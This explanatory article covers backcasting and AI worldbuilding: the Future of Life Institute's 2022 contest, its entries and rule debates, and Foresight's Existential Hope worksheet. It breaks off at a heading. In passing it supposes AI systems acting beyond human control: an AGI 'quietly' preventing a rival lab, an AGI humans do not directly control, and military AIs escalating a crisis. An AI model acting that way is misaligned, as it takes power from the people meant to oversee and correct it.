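# Imagining good AI futures and planning backward from them: the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest and the Foresight Institute's existential hope exercises

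## What does it mean to plan backward from a good future with AI?

Backcasting is a planning method in which people choose a desirable future and then work back to the steps and conditions that would lead to it. Energy researchers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and most of its users since then have worked on sustainability in transport, water, food and cities. Two nonprofits have applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, ran a contest in 2022 for detailed depictions of a good 2045 with advanced AI. The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote beneficial science and technology, encourages people to imagine good futures through its Existential Hope program.

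Much of this work assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, may arrive within decades. Whether that goes well depends heavily on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. It also depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People would have time to notice mistakes and change laws during a takeoff that lasts decades, but almost none during one that lasts weeks.

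### Backcasting, forecasting and scenarios

*Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) uses a common scheme that sorts studies of the future by the question researchers start from. Forecasters ask what will happen. They start from the present, look for trends and causes, and attach likelihoods to outcomes. People who write exploratory scenarios ask what can happen, and usually describe a set of widely different futures so that an organisation can prepare for more than one. Backcasters ask how somebody could reach a given target.

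A forecaster studying AI and paid work would estimate what share of today's jobs machines will do by 2045. A scenario writer might describe three versions of 2045 without preferring any of them: one where automation stalls, one where a few firms own all the machines, and one where governments tax those firms heavily. A backcaster would begin with a 2045 in which people live well while doing little paid work, then ask what laws, incomes and machines that world needs and when each has to be in place.

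Kishita and colleagues point out that a target-driven scenario shows how to reach a goal, but not whether the goal is worth having. Some backcasters even start from an undesirable endpoint. Since the method doesn't determine which future is good, somebody has to choose one and defend that choice separately.

### From an energy dispute to a general method

The usual starting point is *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976), a *Foreign Affairs* article by Amory Lovins, a consultant physicist who also represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth. It compared two paths that the United States could follow over the next fifty years. American energy demand was then about 75 quadrillion BTU a year, and most official projections had it growing to between 130 and 170 quadrillion by 2000. On this "hard" path, the country would by then have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired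 power stations. On Lovins's "soft" path, demand would be about 95 quadrillion in 2000 and fall afterwards, and renewable sources such as sun, wind and fuel from plants would meet virtually all needs by 2025.

The order of Lovins's reasoning made his sketch more than a rival forecast. He complained that planners on the hard path looked ahead one power station at a time, whereas his own sketch "works backward from a strategic goal" and shows what people must do by when. His best illustration is a hot water tank. A country that aims to run on renewable energy will still need fossil fuels for some decades. So a neighbourhood that installs shared heating now should choose tanks that coal can heat today and solar collectors can heat later, which it would have no reason to do if it planned only for next winter.

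Lovins also thought that the two paths were mutually exclusive, because money, time and infrastructure committed to the hard path make the soft one increasingly difficult to reach. The risk that early choices will rule out some futures is a large part of why people plan backward. The article is loose as a worked plan, however. Lovins called his proportions illustrative, left the exact computations to other groups, and was openly arguing for one side.

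Lovins went on to call the approach backwards-looking analysis. John Robinson coined the name that stuck in *Energy backcasting* (1982), which sets out the procedure as choosing policy goals and then determining how to meet them. Eight years later Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead and for human activity in general, with environment and development as the main application. Kishita and colleagues list the steps of that version, here with a country that wants to give up fossil fuels as the example:

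1. Determine the objectives. The planners settle why they are doing the study and what it should help to decide.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. "Clean energy" becomes something they can check, such as no fossil fuels by 2060 and no home colder than today.
3. Describe the present system: how much energy the country uses, for what, and from where.
4. Specify the exogenous variables, the facts that the planners cannot set, such as population growth or the world price of copper.
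5. Carry out the scenario analysis. The planners construct the future that meets the targets and connect it with the present.
6. Carry out the impact analysis. They work out what the scenario would do to people, the economy and the environment, and go back to step five if the results are impossible or intolerable.

The purpose was to compare the feasibility and consequences of different futures, and Robinson did not expect a blueprint.

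Step four is harder for AI than for energy. An energy planner can look up a population projection and be wrong by a modest amount. Someone planning toward a good future with AGI has to make assumptions about how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff goes, and serious opinions on both vary enormously. These are background variables, meaning facts that planners cannot choose. A backward plan that assumes favorable values for them without saying so can look complete and still fail at the first step.

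Backcasting has become more flexible since Robinson. *Walking together by asking questions* (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, 2026) reviews 118 articles on backcasting and on prefiguration, which means building pieces of a desired society now, as eco-villages do. It summarises backcasting as envisioning desirable futures, analysing the present and its past, and developing strategies to get from the present to those futures. Practitioners now tend to consider several futures and let participants renegotiate the direction as they learn. Some groups give up the fixed endpoint and work backward from principles that any acceptable future would have to satisfy.

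Saglietti and colleagues also recommend separating ends from means. In their energy example, "no fossil carbon emissions" is an end, and switching from oil to biofuels is only one means to it. The two are also easy to confuse when imagining a future with AI. A vision could easily present "a single international laboratory builds AGI" as a goal, when it is a contested means to an end such as "nobody can use AI to seize power." Saglietti and colleagues also warn that backcasting can slide into wishful thinking or carry today's assumptions into the future unexamined. Their review is good evidence of what practitioners now take backcasting to be, but they did not test whether plans made this way turn out better.

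### What worldbuilding adds

Worldbuilding comes from fiction and means constructing a detailed and internally consistent imagined world. Novelists and film studios do it to give their stories a setting. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre explains it using *Star Wars*, where faster-than-light travel is easy, robots never get much beyond human level, and the planets have their own politics and history. Viewers learn these rules and would notice if something from *Star Trek* appeared.

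The Future of Life Institute's contest applied worldbuilding to our own world. Each finished entry, or worldbuild, described a future and the history that led to it. The rules in *Worldbuilding competition* required worlds to be believable and consistent, but not the most probable. Emergency and defence planners also use worldbuilding, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post by elteerkers, who runs Foresight's Existential Hope program, and Skoglund. The post cites a paper from the research organisation RAND that recommends worldbuilding as a way to bring human choice back into thinking about technology.

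Worldbuilding helps backcasting mainly by making the endpoint more detailed. Lovins's 2025 was a curve on a chart, whereas a worldbuilder has to describe how people in that future live day to day, earn money, vote, fall ill and quarrel, and which institutions deal with all this. That detail can reveal contradictions between parts of the world. Suppose a story set in 2045 follows a nurse who lives comfortably on two days' work a week because machines do the rest. If her extra income is a public dividend from AI profits, the history must include a year when some government gained the power to tax those profits, and the economic figures must show profits large enough to share. If AI companies in the same world moved offshore in 2035 to escape taxes, that conflicts with the dividend, and the worldbuilder has to revise one or the other.

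The problem would not have come up in a vaguer vision. But passing the test proves little by itself, because a future can be reasonably consistent and still be unreachable from the present, as the world of *Star Wars* is.

### Timelines told forward and chains built backward

A history that ends in a good future can look like backcasting even if nobody worked backward to write it. Suppose Ana wants fresh bread on the table at seven on Sunday evening. In a story told forward, she mixes the dough after lunch, bakes it in the afternoon and serves it at seven, which sounds fine. If she works backward from seven instead, she sees that the loaf needs an hour to cool, so it must leave the oven at six. It bakes for 45 minutes, so it must go in at a quarter past five. The dough rises for three hours, so she must finish mixing it by a quarter past two. She needs yeast for that, but she has none and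 the shop closes on Sundays, so her plan has to start on Saturday.

Nothing in the forward story was false, but it left out the important question of what must already be true before each step can happen. Working backward can also show that a plan can no longer work. If it is already Sunday, for example, Ana should consider rice instead.

The same thing happens with AI, where the stakes are higher. Someone can easily write a timeline in which the major powers agree in 2034 to limit the largest AI training runs and inspectors confirm in 2036 that everyone complies. A planner working back from 2036 would see that the inspectors need a technique for measuring what a data centre is computing, a legal right to enter, and enough trained people. The legal right requires a treaty, and each government needs a reason to accept foreign inspectors before it will sign. The technique may take years to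 develop, in which case work on it has to begin well before 2034. This last finding is the useful one because people can act on it now.

Such a chain gives the conditions a milestone needs, but meeting them all does not guarantee the milestone. Governments with perfect inspection tools can still refuse to sign. Many milestones can also be reached in more than one way. If monitoring chips could replace inspectors, a right of entry is no longer strictly necessary, and the plan has to include alternative routes. People are too quick to call a condition necessary before ruling out such alternatives.

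Aguirre described the contest in terms of backcasting, in which entrants imagine a world and then say "what would have to happen between now and then". The entry form asked for two events and one data point for every year from 2022 to 2045, which entrants could fill in by working either forward from 2022 or backward from 2045. The timeline did not require them to show that one year's events made the next year's possible, though separate questions about how the world had overcome particular challenges pushed them somewhat toward explaining conditions and causes.

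### Existential hope, narrow and wide

"Existential hope", the phrase Foresight uses for its program, began as a technical term. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) wanted a better definition of existential catastrophe. Human extinction clearly counts, but they thought a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow should count too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers such a regime because it includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The definition works less well when a slight chance of escape remains. If people do escape, the loss was not permanent, yet entering the regime was plainly the kind of disaster the term is meant to cover.

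Their answer was to count in expected value: multiply the value of each possible future by its probability, and add up the results. "Value" here stands for whatever people care about and want in the world. The definitions are then short:

- An existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.
- An existential eucatastrophe is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.
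- Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe.

Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, every other future is worth 0, and humanity has a 70 percent chance of flourishing. The expected value is 70. Now suppose a regime takes over the world, people have a 10 percent chance of ever escaping it, and escape would restore the 70 percent chance of flourishing. The expected value falls to 0.10 × 70 = 7.

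| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regime takes over | 70 | 7 | Catastrophe: 90 percent lost |
| People escape | 7 | 70 | Eucatastrophe: a tenfold gain |
| The last chance of escape disappears | 7 | 0 | A second catastrophe |

While the regime lasts, existential hope is the 10 percent chance of escape. It is a probability, so people can calculate it equally well whatever their mood.

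How much the escape adds to expected value depends largely on how unlikely it was. Had escape been 95 percent likely, expected value under the regime would have been 66.5, and the escape would have added only 3.5. This is why Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the origin of life a probable eucatastrophe, but include multicellular life and intelligence only to the extent that these were not inevitable. Getting past any "great filter", a step that almost no planet's life survives, also counts because it is so unlikely.

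The definitions give no numbers for "large fraction" and "much more", and elteerkers and Skoglund note that Ord later returned to Bostrom's wording. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves suggests that a definition based on lost potential, with potential understood in the best way, is theoretically equivalent to one based on expected value, though she says she has no watertight argument for this.

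Foresight uses these terms much more broadly. *What if the future could actually be good?*, from the newsletter of its Existential Hope program, explains existential hope, originally defined as a probability, as the belief that humanity can build a future in which it flourishes rather than merely survives. Foresight's definition of a eucatastrophe is close to the 2015 one and still requires a much higher expected value, but the examples on its website are inventions such as safe fusion energy and cryopreservation, which means storing bodies or brains at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later.

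Fusion and cryopreservation probably would not meet the original definition of a eucatastrophe, or at least not obviously. Fusion could make energy cheap and clean for billions of people and still leave the odds of a good long-term future about where they were. In the invented numbers, if it raised the chance of flourishing from 70 to 72 percent, expected value would go from 70 to 72. Cryopreservation might save a great many lives without settling who holds power in a thousand years. According to elteerkers and Skoglund, Cotton-Barratt would not count successful whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a mind on a computer), or even full automation of the labour needed to give everyone a comfortable life, because the effect of each on long-term expected value is unclear. Cheap energy might shift the odds a great deal by preventing wars, but that needs an argument before fusion can be called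 a eucatastrophe.

The wider usage has some support in the original paper. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that people who try to make the world robustly ready for whatever comes are already seeking to increase existential hope. The wider usage also suits backcasting better. An engineer can list what a fusion plant needs and work back from there, but a planner wouldn't know where to start with "much more expected value."

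## How did the Future of Life Institute's contest work, and what did entrants imagine?

Entrants to the 2022 contest had a far more definite place to start. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum that January, the organisers set out seven ground rules, the facts about 2045 that every entry had to accept:

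1. The year is 2045.
2. AGI has existed for at least five years.
3. Technology is advancing fast, and AI is transforming the world "sector by sector".
4. The United States, the EU and China have kept up a steady but uneasy balance of power.
5. India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
6. The world still has its problems, but no major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
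7. The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

The organisers soon added a note explaining this list. They wanted entrants to work out how the world could avoid wars, catastrophes and sudden shifts of power as AGI arrives, so they set peace and balance as the outcome and left entrants to explain how it came about.

### What the organisers wanted and what they asked for

The contest's organizers had four aims. They wanted people to start thinking more positively about the future, since films and news mostly show dystopias. They hoped to pick up ideas for their own policy work and for projects to run or fund, as they had at a worldbuilding event in 2019. They also wanted to find collaborators outside their usual circles, especially creative people, and to get better at talking about risk.

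On that last aim, they reasoned that a vivid picture of danger makes people oppose a technology outright because disaster is possible, however improbable. Telling people that experts can reduce the danger doesn't help much, because it gives them no reason to accept any risk. A concrete picture of what they stand to gain might give them one. Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, described its ambition modestly in the IEEE Spectrum article *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022): "We're not trying to push utopia."

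Each entry had four parts:

- The year-by-year timeline to 2045. Judges marked down anyone who covered fewer than 23 years, and fewer than ten meant disqualification.
- Two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each following one person through a day in 2045.
- Answers to 14 questions, nearly all in under 250 words. Entrants had to say how AGI had stayed safe, whether one AI system was far stronger than the rest, and how the world had avoided an arms race.
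- One original piece in a medium other than text, such as a picture, a song or a video, lasting no more than five minutes.

Some questions made it hard for entrants to describe only the good parts of their imagined worlds. They had to give the life expectancy of the richest 1 percent and the poorest 20 percent, and name human rights that Americans enjoyed less in 2045 than in 2022.

Entering the contest took a lot of work, and most people who signed up did not finish. The Millennium Project (2022), a futures research group whose own team took a fourth place, counted about 500 registrations. The Future of Life Institute received 144 finished entries from 352 people in 44 countries and picked 20 finalists. It then invited public comments and announced the winners on 30 June 2022.

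Sources give different totals for the prize money. The institute advertised "$100,000+" in January and "up to $100,000" on its contest page, while IEEE Spectrum reported up to $140,000 in May. The prizes listed in the January announcement add up to at most $70,000: $20,000 for first place, two second prizes of $10,000 each, five third prizes of $2,000 each, ten fourth prizes of $1,000 each, and up to five discretionary prizes of $2,000 each. The institute may have added prizes later. The safest figure is its own $100,000, as an advertised maximum rather than the amount it paid out.

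### "Peace Through Prophecy", read backward

Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley won a second prize with "Peace Through Prophecy", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* (2023), a podcast about the winning entries. Wagner (2022) published long extracts in *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045*. The extracts run forward from 2024, but their logic is easier to test by starting at the end and working backward.

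In this world in 2045, anyone can use AI of roughly human ability through an online service, but the hardware and source code stay locked away. A few slightly superhuman AGIs work on medicine and AI safety under strict limits. The most advanced designs never leave secure laboratories.

This arrangement works only if nobody else is building a rival, so the great powers have already agreed to stop the race, through the Delhi Accords of 2040. Governments nationalise the leading laboratories and merge them into a single Alignment Project. They also take over chip factories and supercomputers, ban dangerous research outside the project, and cap the pace of economic growth so that no country can use AI to pull ahead.

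Governments would be unlikely to sign that without a scare, and they get one in 2038. American and Chinese military AI systems on either side of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments, and each side's systems then respond to the other's deployments. For about a day each country wrongly believes that the other is invading, until high-level talks end what people later call the Flash Crash War.

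Governments must also have become much better at making decisions by 2038, because a fright alone is not enough. Covid-19 frightened governments too, and Wagner cites their poor response as especially clear evidence that today's institutions cannot coordinate or decide well enough to develop AI safely. In this world, governments have adopted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability estimates. Under a system called futarchy, the US Congress chooses a weighted set of measures, such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, instead of passing laws directly. Traders bet on whether a proposed law would improve those measures, and laws with good forecasts pass automatically, within a few basic limits.

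These reforms begin with a 2024 Chinese campaign that encourages local governments to automate their paperwork with AI. Most provinces change little, but a few use economic models to set some tax rates or combine AI with prediction markets. Those provinces do well, and their neighbours and then rival countries copy them to grow as fast.

| Link | What people choose | What has to go right by luck |
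|---|---|---|
| 2024 campaign | Beijing automates local government, and some provinces experiment | The experiments work better than anyone expected |
| Reform spreads | Rival governments copy what works | The reforms that bring growth also bring wiser decisions |
| Flash Crash War, 2038 | Militaries hand too much judgement to AI; diplomats calm things down | The scare is bad enough to change minds and mild enough to survive |
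| Delhi Accords, 2040 | Governments merge the laboratories and control the chips | Truly superhuman designs are still a few years away |
| Tightly held AGI, 2045 | The Alignment Project releases systems slowly | Alignment is solvable in the time available |

Luck matters most at the beginning and the end. Nobody in the story starts the 2024 campaign to make AI safe, and Wagner says the race to govern better began accidentally. The link between 2038 and 2040 is also weaker than it looks. The Flash Crash War happens because several automated systems react to each other too quickly, as in the stock market's flash crash of 2010, not because an AI is misaligned. Leaders could reasonably respond by keeping software away from troop movements, without going as far as merging their AI laboratories.

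In a closing "Note of Caution", Wagner describes the task as telling "the most realistic possible story under a set of unrealistic constraints", and says he doubts that the real world will be so lucky. He adds that even the cooperative civilisation in the story might fail at alignment. He asks readers not to cite any entry as evidence that things will be fine, and says that people will have to push for better institutions. Whether futarchy is worth pushing for is also disputed. A commenter under the post quoted Vaintrob's 2021 essay *Issues with Futarchy*, which advised effective altruists not to spend resources on promoting it.

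### The winner, the Cambridge team and two other finalists

Mako Yass, a programmer and self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland, won first prize alone with "Bridging Demonstration". The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World* episode about it uses the title "To Light". The entry imagines a much stranger 2045, in which dove-shaped drones hand out a living medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. People can transfer their minds into a more durable form, every human owns a nearly equal share of all resources, and some people have moved into space to build huge structures around the sun. Developers keep AI safe by testing what a system intends and expects before they release it, and by sharing alarming results so that countries work together on a safe system. The drama comes from people who refuse the medicine and keep ageing. Yass wants a good future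 to leave room for them but still regards each of their deaths as a tragedy.

Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres shared second place with a world called "Core Central" in the podcast and "Meraki" in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In this world's 2045, an AGI system called Core Central helps run most of the world from a supercomputer under Antarctica. It delegates matters such as health and education to regional and specialised Cores, and people mostly deal with friendly humanoid Avatars who work as teachers, doctors and diplomats. A UN agency of humans and Avatars checks that the system takes account of many cultures' values. As the timeline ends, countries are about to vote on merging into a single state.

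Two members of the team, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that the seven members each worked on their own parts first and fitted them together later, which is why the world has no single storyline. Burden preferred one AGI to two because two powerful systems with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity. He admitted that so much centralisation risks totalitarianism if people get it wrong.

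The other finalists disagreed just as much about who should be in charge. Rebecca Rapple imagined an AGI named TAI that humans do not directly control. It is connected to nearly every human brain and issues a currency that people earn by doing good and lose by hoarding. A team from Nairobi (Conrad Whitaker, Dexter Findley and Tracey Kamande) imagined more than a thousand AGIs that humans raise much like children, in the hope that they will learn morality the same way. Rapple trusted the AGI, while Wagner's team trusted treaties and locked laboratories, and the Cambridge team trusted a central system that people supervise.

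### Could five years of AGI leave the balance of power intact?

Yass entered mainly because commenters on the Future of Life Institute's announcement were saying that nobody could meet the rules. One commenter expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, and with it a technological singularity, meaning change too fast and deep for anyone to foresee what follows. If so, no plausible story could obey the rules. Another commenter, Czynski, argued that even a slow takeoff would upset geopolitics and revolutionise many or all industries at once, and wrote that the rules amounted to "no takeoff at all".

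The most careful reply started from an influential definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two years. Output that doubles in eight years grows by about 9 percent a year, roughly three times the usual rate. Suppose growth reaches 9 percent halfway through those eight years and an entrant counts the AI of that moment as AGI. The slow doubling then has four years left, and the fast one, at about 41 percent a year, takes two more. At least six years therefore pass between AGI and the singularity, so an entrant who puts AGI in 2040 can describe 2045 before everything becomes unrecognisable.

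This makes the dates plausible if the entrant uses "AGI" for a fairly early stage of the technology, but it does much less to explain how the balance of power would hold. Czynski answered that growth on this scale would still cause massive disruption, and China's history supports that. Its economy grew 9 or 10 percent a year for about three decades, which rearranged world politics. The balance might survive if all three powers sped up together, but an entrant would then have to explain why none of them pulled ahead, which is close to what the organisers were asking for.

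One of the organisers also replied that the aim was a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting". They had kept the rest of the world familiar in the spirit of "varying one thing at a time", without claiming that such a world was the most likely. The organiser added that Metaculus, a forecasting site, gave about a 20 percent chance to a takeoff of more than 60 months. That leaves about an 80 percent chance of a takeoff too quick for the rules, which concedes a good deal to the critics. Varying one thing at a time also works only when the other things can stay the same, and the critics argued that AGI would change them.

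Another participant, kokotajlod, suggested a way around the problem. An aligned AGI might already have mature technology, but release it slowly because people asked it to, and leave many decisions to the old governments because people still wanted them to matter. The balance of power would then last by courtesy of the AGI. A commenter who was defending the contest welcomed this as exactly the work the institute wanted, and the organiser agreed with most of that commenter's reply. Czynski objected that a second laboratory would soon build a less restrained AGI, to which somebody else answered that the original one could quietly prevent it. (kokotajlod had a separate worry, that entrants would simply assume easy values for background variables such as the difficulty of alignment.)

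Czynski thought a truly good future would have to look frightening to people today, so a familiar-looking one was propaganda. The contest's defender replied that an unlikely story can still be a useful target, as the business plans of ambitious start-ups often are. This commenter thought a scenario with a 30 percent chance was fine, but one with a 0.001 percent chance might mislead people about the odds.

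The judges read the rules loosely, giving first prize to a world with mind transfer and colonies around the sun, and a second prize to one in which the great powers may be about to dissolve themselves. Critics were right that the rules, taken literally, describe an improbable 2045, but some entrants still imagined radical change.

### How the dates look from 2026

Enough time has passed to compare the early years of one timeline with what happened. *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022) contains the full list that David Wood, writing as dw2, submitted on 11 April 2022.

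| Year | Wood's timeline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US midterm elections leave the government deadlocked | Largely right: Republicans took the House and Democrats kept the Senate |
| 2022 | A major "stablecoin", a cryptocurrency meant to hold a fixed value, collapses and does wide damage | Right: TerraUSD collapsed in May, and several crypto firms failed after it |
| 2023 | Fake news driven by AI sets off riots that kill more than 10,000 people | Did not happen |
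| 2023 | The G7 becomes the D16, a group of 16 leading democracies | Did not happen |
| 2024 | South Korea begins a nationwide trial of basic income | Did not happen |
| 2024 | An offshoot of ISIS releases an engineered virus | Did not happen |
| 2024 | Iran and Israel fight a bitter cyberwar | Partly right: they attacked each other directly, but the main exchanges were missiles, drones and air strikes |
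| 2025 | Floods and storms kill tens of thousands in North America and Europe, and a rushed geoengineering trial follows | Did not happen |
| 2025 | The US president appoints a Secretary for the Future, and more states adopt ranked-choice voting | No such post exists, and several states banned ranked-choice voting |
| 2026 | A song made entirely by AI tops the hit parade | Close, and early: one topped a US chart of country music downloads in November 2025 |
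| 2026 | Popular opposition brings down Russia's president | Vladimir Putin began a new six-year term in 2024 and was still in office as 2026 began |

The contest did not ask for forecasts and Wood was not making one, so a poor score doesn't count much against the timeline. The items that came true were also the less ambitious ones. The timeline is more doubtful in assuming that nearly every disaster makes people wiser. The riots create interest in better rules for technology, the virus and the cyberwar lead to international commitments, and the storms lead to shared action on climate. In the real 2022, by contrast, the crypto exchange FTX failed six months after TerraUSD. Wagner's Flash Crash War also depends on the hope that disaster will make people wiser.

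Entrants' worlds had to have AGI by 2040 at the latest, and Wood has the last prominent sceptic accept in 2036 that it exists. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives much earlier dates. Its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development a lot. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

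AGI arriving that early would still satisfy the rule, which says "at least" five years. But the world would then have to be recognisable some 17 years after AGI, and the slow-takeoff arithmetic covers only about six. Early AGI is the biggest problem for plans that start with slow institutional change. Wagner wrote in 2022 that better governance might help a great deal with AI by 2070 but not by 2030, and in "Peace Through Prophecy" 16 years pass between the first reforms and the Delhi Accords.

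### What the institute did next

The *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), which also announced the winners, presented the institute's first follow-up to the worldbuilding contest, a television competition called the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest. Hollywood, Health and Society, a group that advises screenwriters, ran it with the institute and the Writers Guild of America East. Writers had to submit the pilot episode of a series set in a future that most people would like to live in and that is achievable from the present. The script also had to explain along the way how the world got there, much as the worldbuilding contest's timelines did.

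The podcast followed in September and October 2023. Over eight episodes, Guillaume Riesen interviewed the makers of eight prize-winning worlds, and the institute said in each episode that it did not endorse the ideas. In 2025 the institute launched *Tomorrow's AI*, an interactive website of scenarios for advanced AI. Unlike the contest, the site includes futures that go badly.

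## How do the Foresight Institute's existential hope exercises work?

The Future of Life Institute also funds Foresight's Existential Hope program. Its grant page, *Foresight Institute* (2026), lists $485,000 to expand the program and bring in people from more parts of the world. Beatrice Erkers runs the program and hosts its podcast with Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president. Their guests describe a future they would like and how their own work could help achieve it. The program also supports seven early-career scientists and entrepreneurs each year, according to Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*.

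### From a workshop to an online course

In February 2023 the program held an Existential Hope Day in San Francisco. The speakers included Toby Ord, who helped define existential hope in 2015, and Anna Yelizarova, who had managed the Future of Life Institute's contest. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) gives the main aim as getting a clearer idea of what positive futures may look like, and includes six scenarios that participants wrote that day.

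The scenarios are short and dreamy. "Flying Cows" describes people riding flying electric bicycles over the countryside among drone birds. It names climate change and corporate control of AI as huge obstacles, but doesn't explain how anyone overcame them. Only "Good Singularity" has dates, and they mark signs of progress rather than the steps needed to achieve it. Ten years from now there are fewer wars and Americans think better of Congress, and after fifty years the world is peaceful and AI still follows human values.

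A hackathon followed in 2024. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Hackathon Winner* describes one winning team, which wants consumer technology to use AI to make people happier. Foresight also ran a worldbuilding challenge set in 2045, as the Future of Life Institute's contest was. Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* describes the winning world, "Cities of Orare", where people across Africa and then elsewhere use AI-powered prediction markets called Orare to make policy and share out wealth. In the second-placed "Rising Choir", according to the Foresight Institute, a system called V.O.I.C.E. helps people take part in democracy, solar power and batteries make energy abundant, and every household has a humanoid robot.

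Both teams put a lot of faith in technology for making decisions together, much as Wagner's team did in "Peace Through Prophecy". Prediction market prices can help voters judge which policy would raise incomes, but voters still have to agree on whose incomes matter most.

In 2025 Foresight and the Future of Life Institute released a free course on the teaching site Udemy. Its lecturers include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and the historian and novelist Ada Palmer. Erkers wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the username elte, that the course probably offered few new ideas to people who already worry about AI risk. She wanted it to reach newcomers, especially people without technical jobs. In May 2026 the program's newsletter, Existential Hope, announced another competition, the AI Futures Challenge 2026, with $10,000 in prizes.

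### The course worksheet

Participants build their world in Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet*, a few questions at a time. They all start from the same scenario, set in 2035. AI is powerful but people still direct it, and it speeds up work in medicine, energy, materials and space. But automation has badly disrupted knowledge work, regulation and income support have not kept up, and many people are missing out on the benefits.

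This starting scenario is gloomier than the 2022 contest, whose rules guaranteed a bright future. It is also a little confusing, because the troubled scenario and the participant's hopeful vision are both set in 2035. A participant who imagines that every former office worker has a good income by then has arguably broken the rules. The most sensible reading is that each participant improves one part of a world that still has serious problems.

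The course has five modules:

1. **Hope and vision.** Participants name one thing that gives them hope, explain why it matters to them, and write a one-sentence vision with an action, a person or thing to act on, and an outcome.
2. **Technology.** They choose a technology and describe the problem it helps to solve, how it has changed life by 2035, who drives its development and what unintended consequences follow. They also explain what AI adds, and label that AI as "Tool AI" or "Replacement AI".
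3. **Values and governance.** They list three to five values and design one governance mechanism that upholds at least two of them.
4. **Backcasting.** They answer eight questions about how the world reached their vision.
5. **Final summary.** They name their world and describe two technologies, an institution, a transformed sector and a major crisis that people overcame. They finish by explaining why the future is desirable and which part of it might be too easy.

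Participants can then add their world to an online gallery, anonymously if they like.

Suppose Grace, a pharmacist in Nairobi, takes the course. Her vision is to supply Kenya's county hospitals with a new antibiotic that cures infections resistant to today's drugs. Her technology is AI that helps chemists to design molecules, and her values include fairness and caution. For governance she invents a national board that releases the drug only when older ones fail, with the same rule for rich and poor patients. In the fourth module she might write this:

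| Question | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What is the vision? | In 2035 every county hospital stocks the new antibiotic, and patients recover from infections that used to kill them |
| 2. What happened in 2030? | Chemists using AI found a promising compound |
| 3. What happened in 2033? | The drug passed its trials and the regulator approved it |
| 4. What marked success in 2035? | The last county hospital received its supply |
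| 5. What is one obstacle or ethical tension? | If doctors use the drug too freely, bacteria will become resistant to it |
| 6. What other paths were possible? | A vaccine, or viruses that kill bacteria |
| 7. What could somebody do today? | Fund a laboratory to search for compounds with AI |
| 8. What is too idealistic? | Three years from compound to approval is probably too fast, so approval should come in 2034 |

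### Grace's plan worked backward

Grace's answers make a pleasant and fairly believable story. A true backward chain starts at the end of 2035 instead. The durations here are invented.

- Every county hospital has the drug by the end of 2035. Manufacture and delivery take a year, so the regulator must approve it by the end of 2034.
- The regulator needs a year to review the evidence, so the human trials must finish by the end of 2033.
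- The trials take five years, so they must start by the end of 2028.
- Safety tests and the first batches take 18 months, so chemists must have chosen the compound by the middle of 2027.
- Somebody must also agree to pay before the trials start. Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve, which keeps sales low, so a company may refuse to fund trials unless governments promise to pay for the drug anyway. If governments need two years to agree on that, they must start talking by the end of 2026.

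Grace's compound is therefore about three years late. If chemists find it in the middle of 2030, the last hospital gets the drug at the end of 2038. Her plan also had no buyer, and nothing in the forward story would have made her notice.

The problem comes largely from the order of the questions. Someone who fills in 2030, then 2033, then 2035 can make each event follow from the last without asking what it depends on. The exercise also has no milestone between today and 2030, the period in which Grace's earliest deadlines fall. She did notice the rushed trials during the self-critique, but she responded by moving one date. The question about immediate action was also useful, but she chose the laboratory because her story began there, and the talks about payment are just as urgent.

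Foresight could fix much of this by putting 2035 first and adding the question "What had to be in place before this could happen?" after each date. That would make the course harder, since a newcomer may not know how long a drug trial takes. Grace would still have to look for shortcuts, such as a suitable compound that another company already has in trials.

### AI Pathways: Tool AI and d/acc

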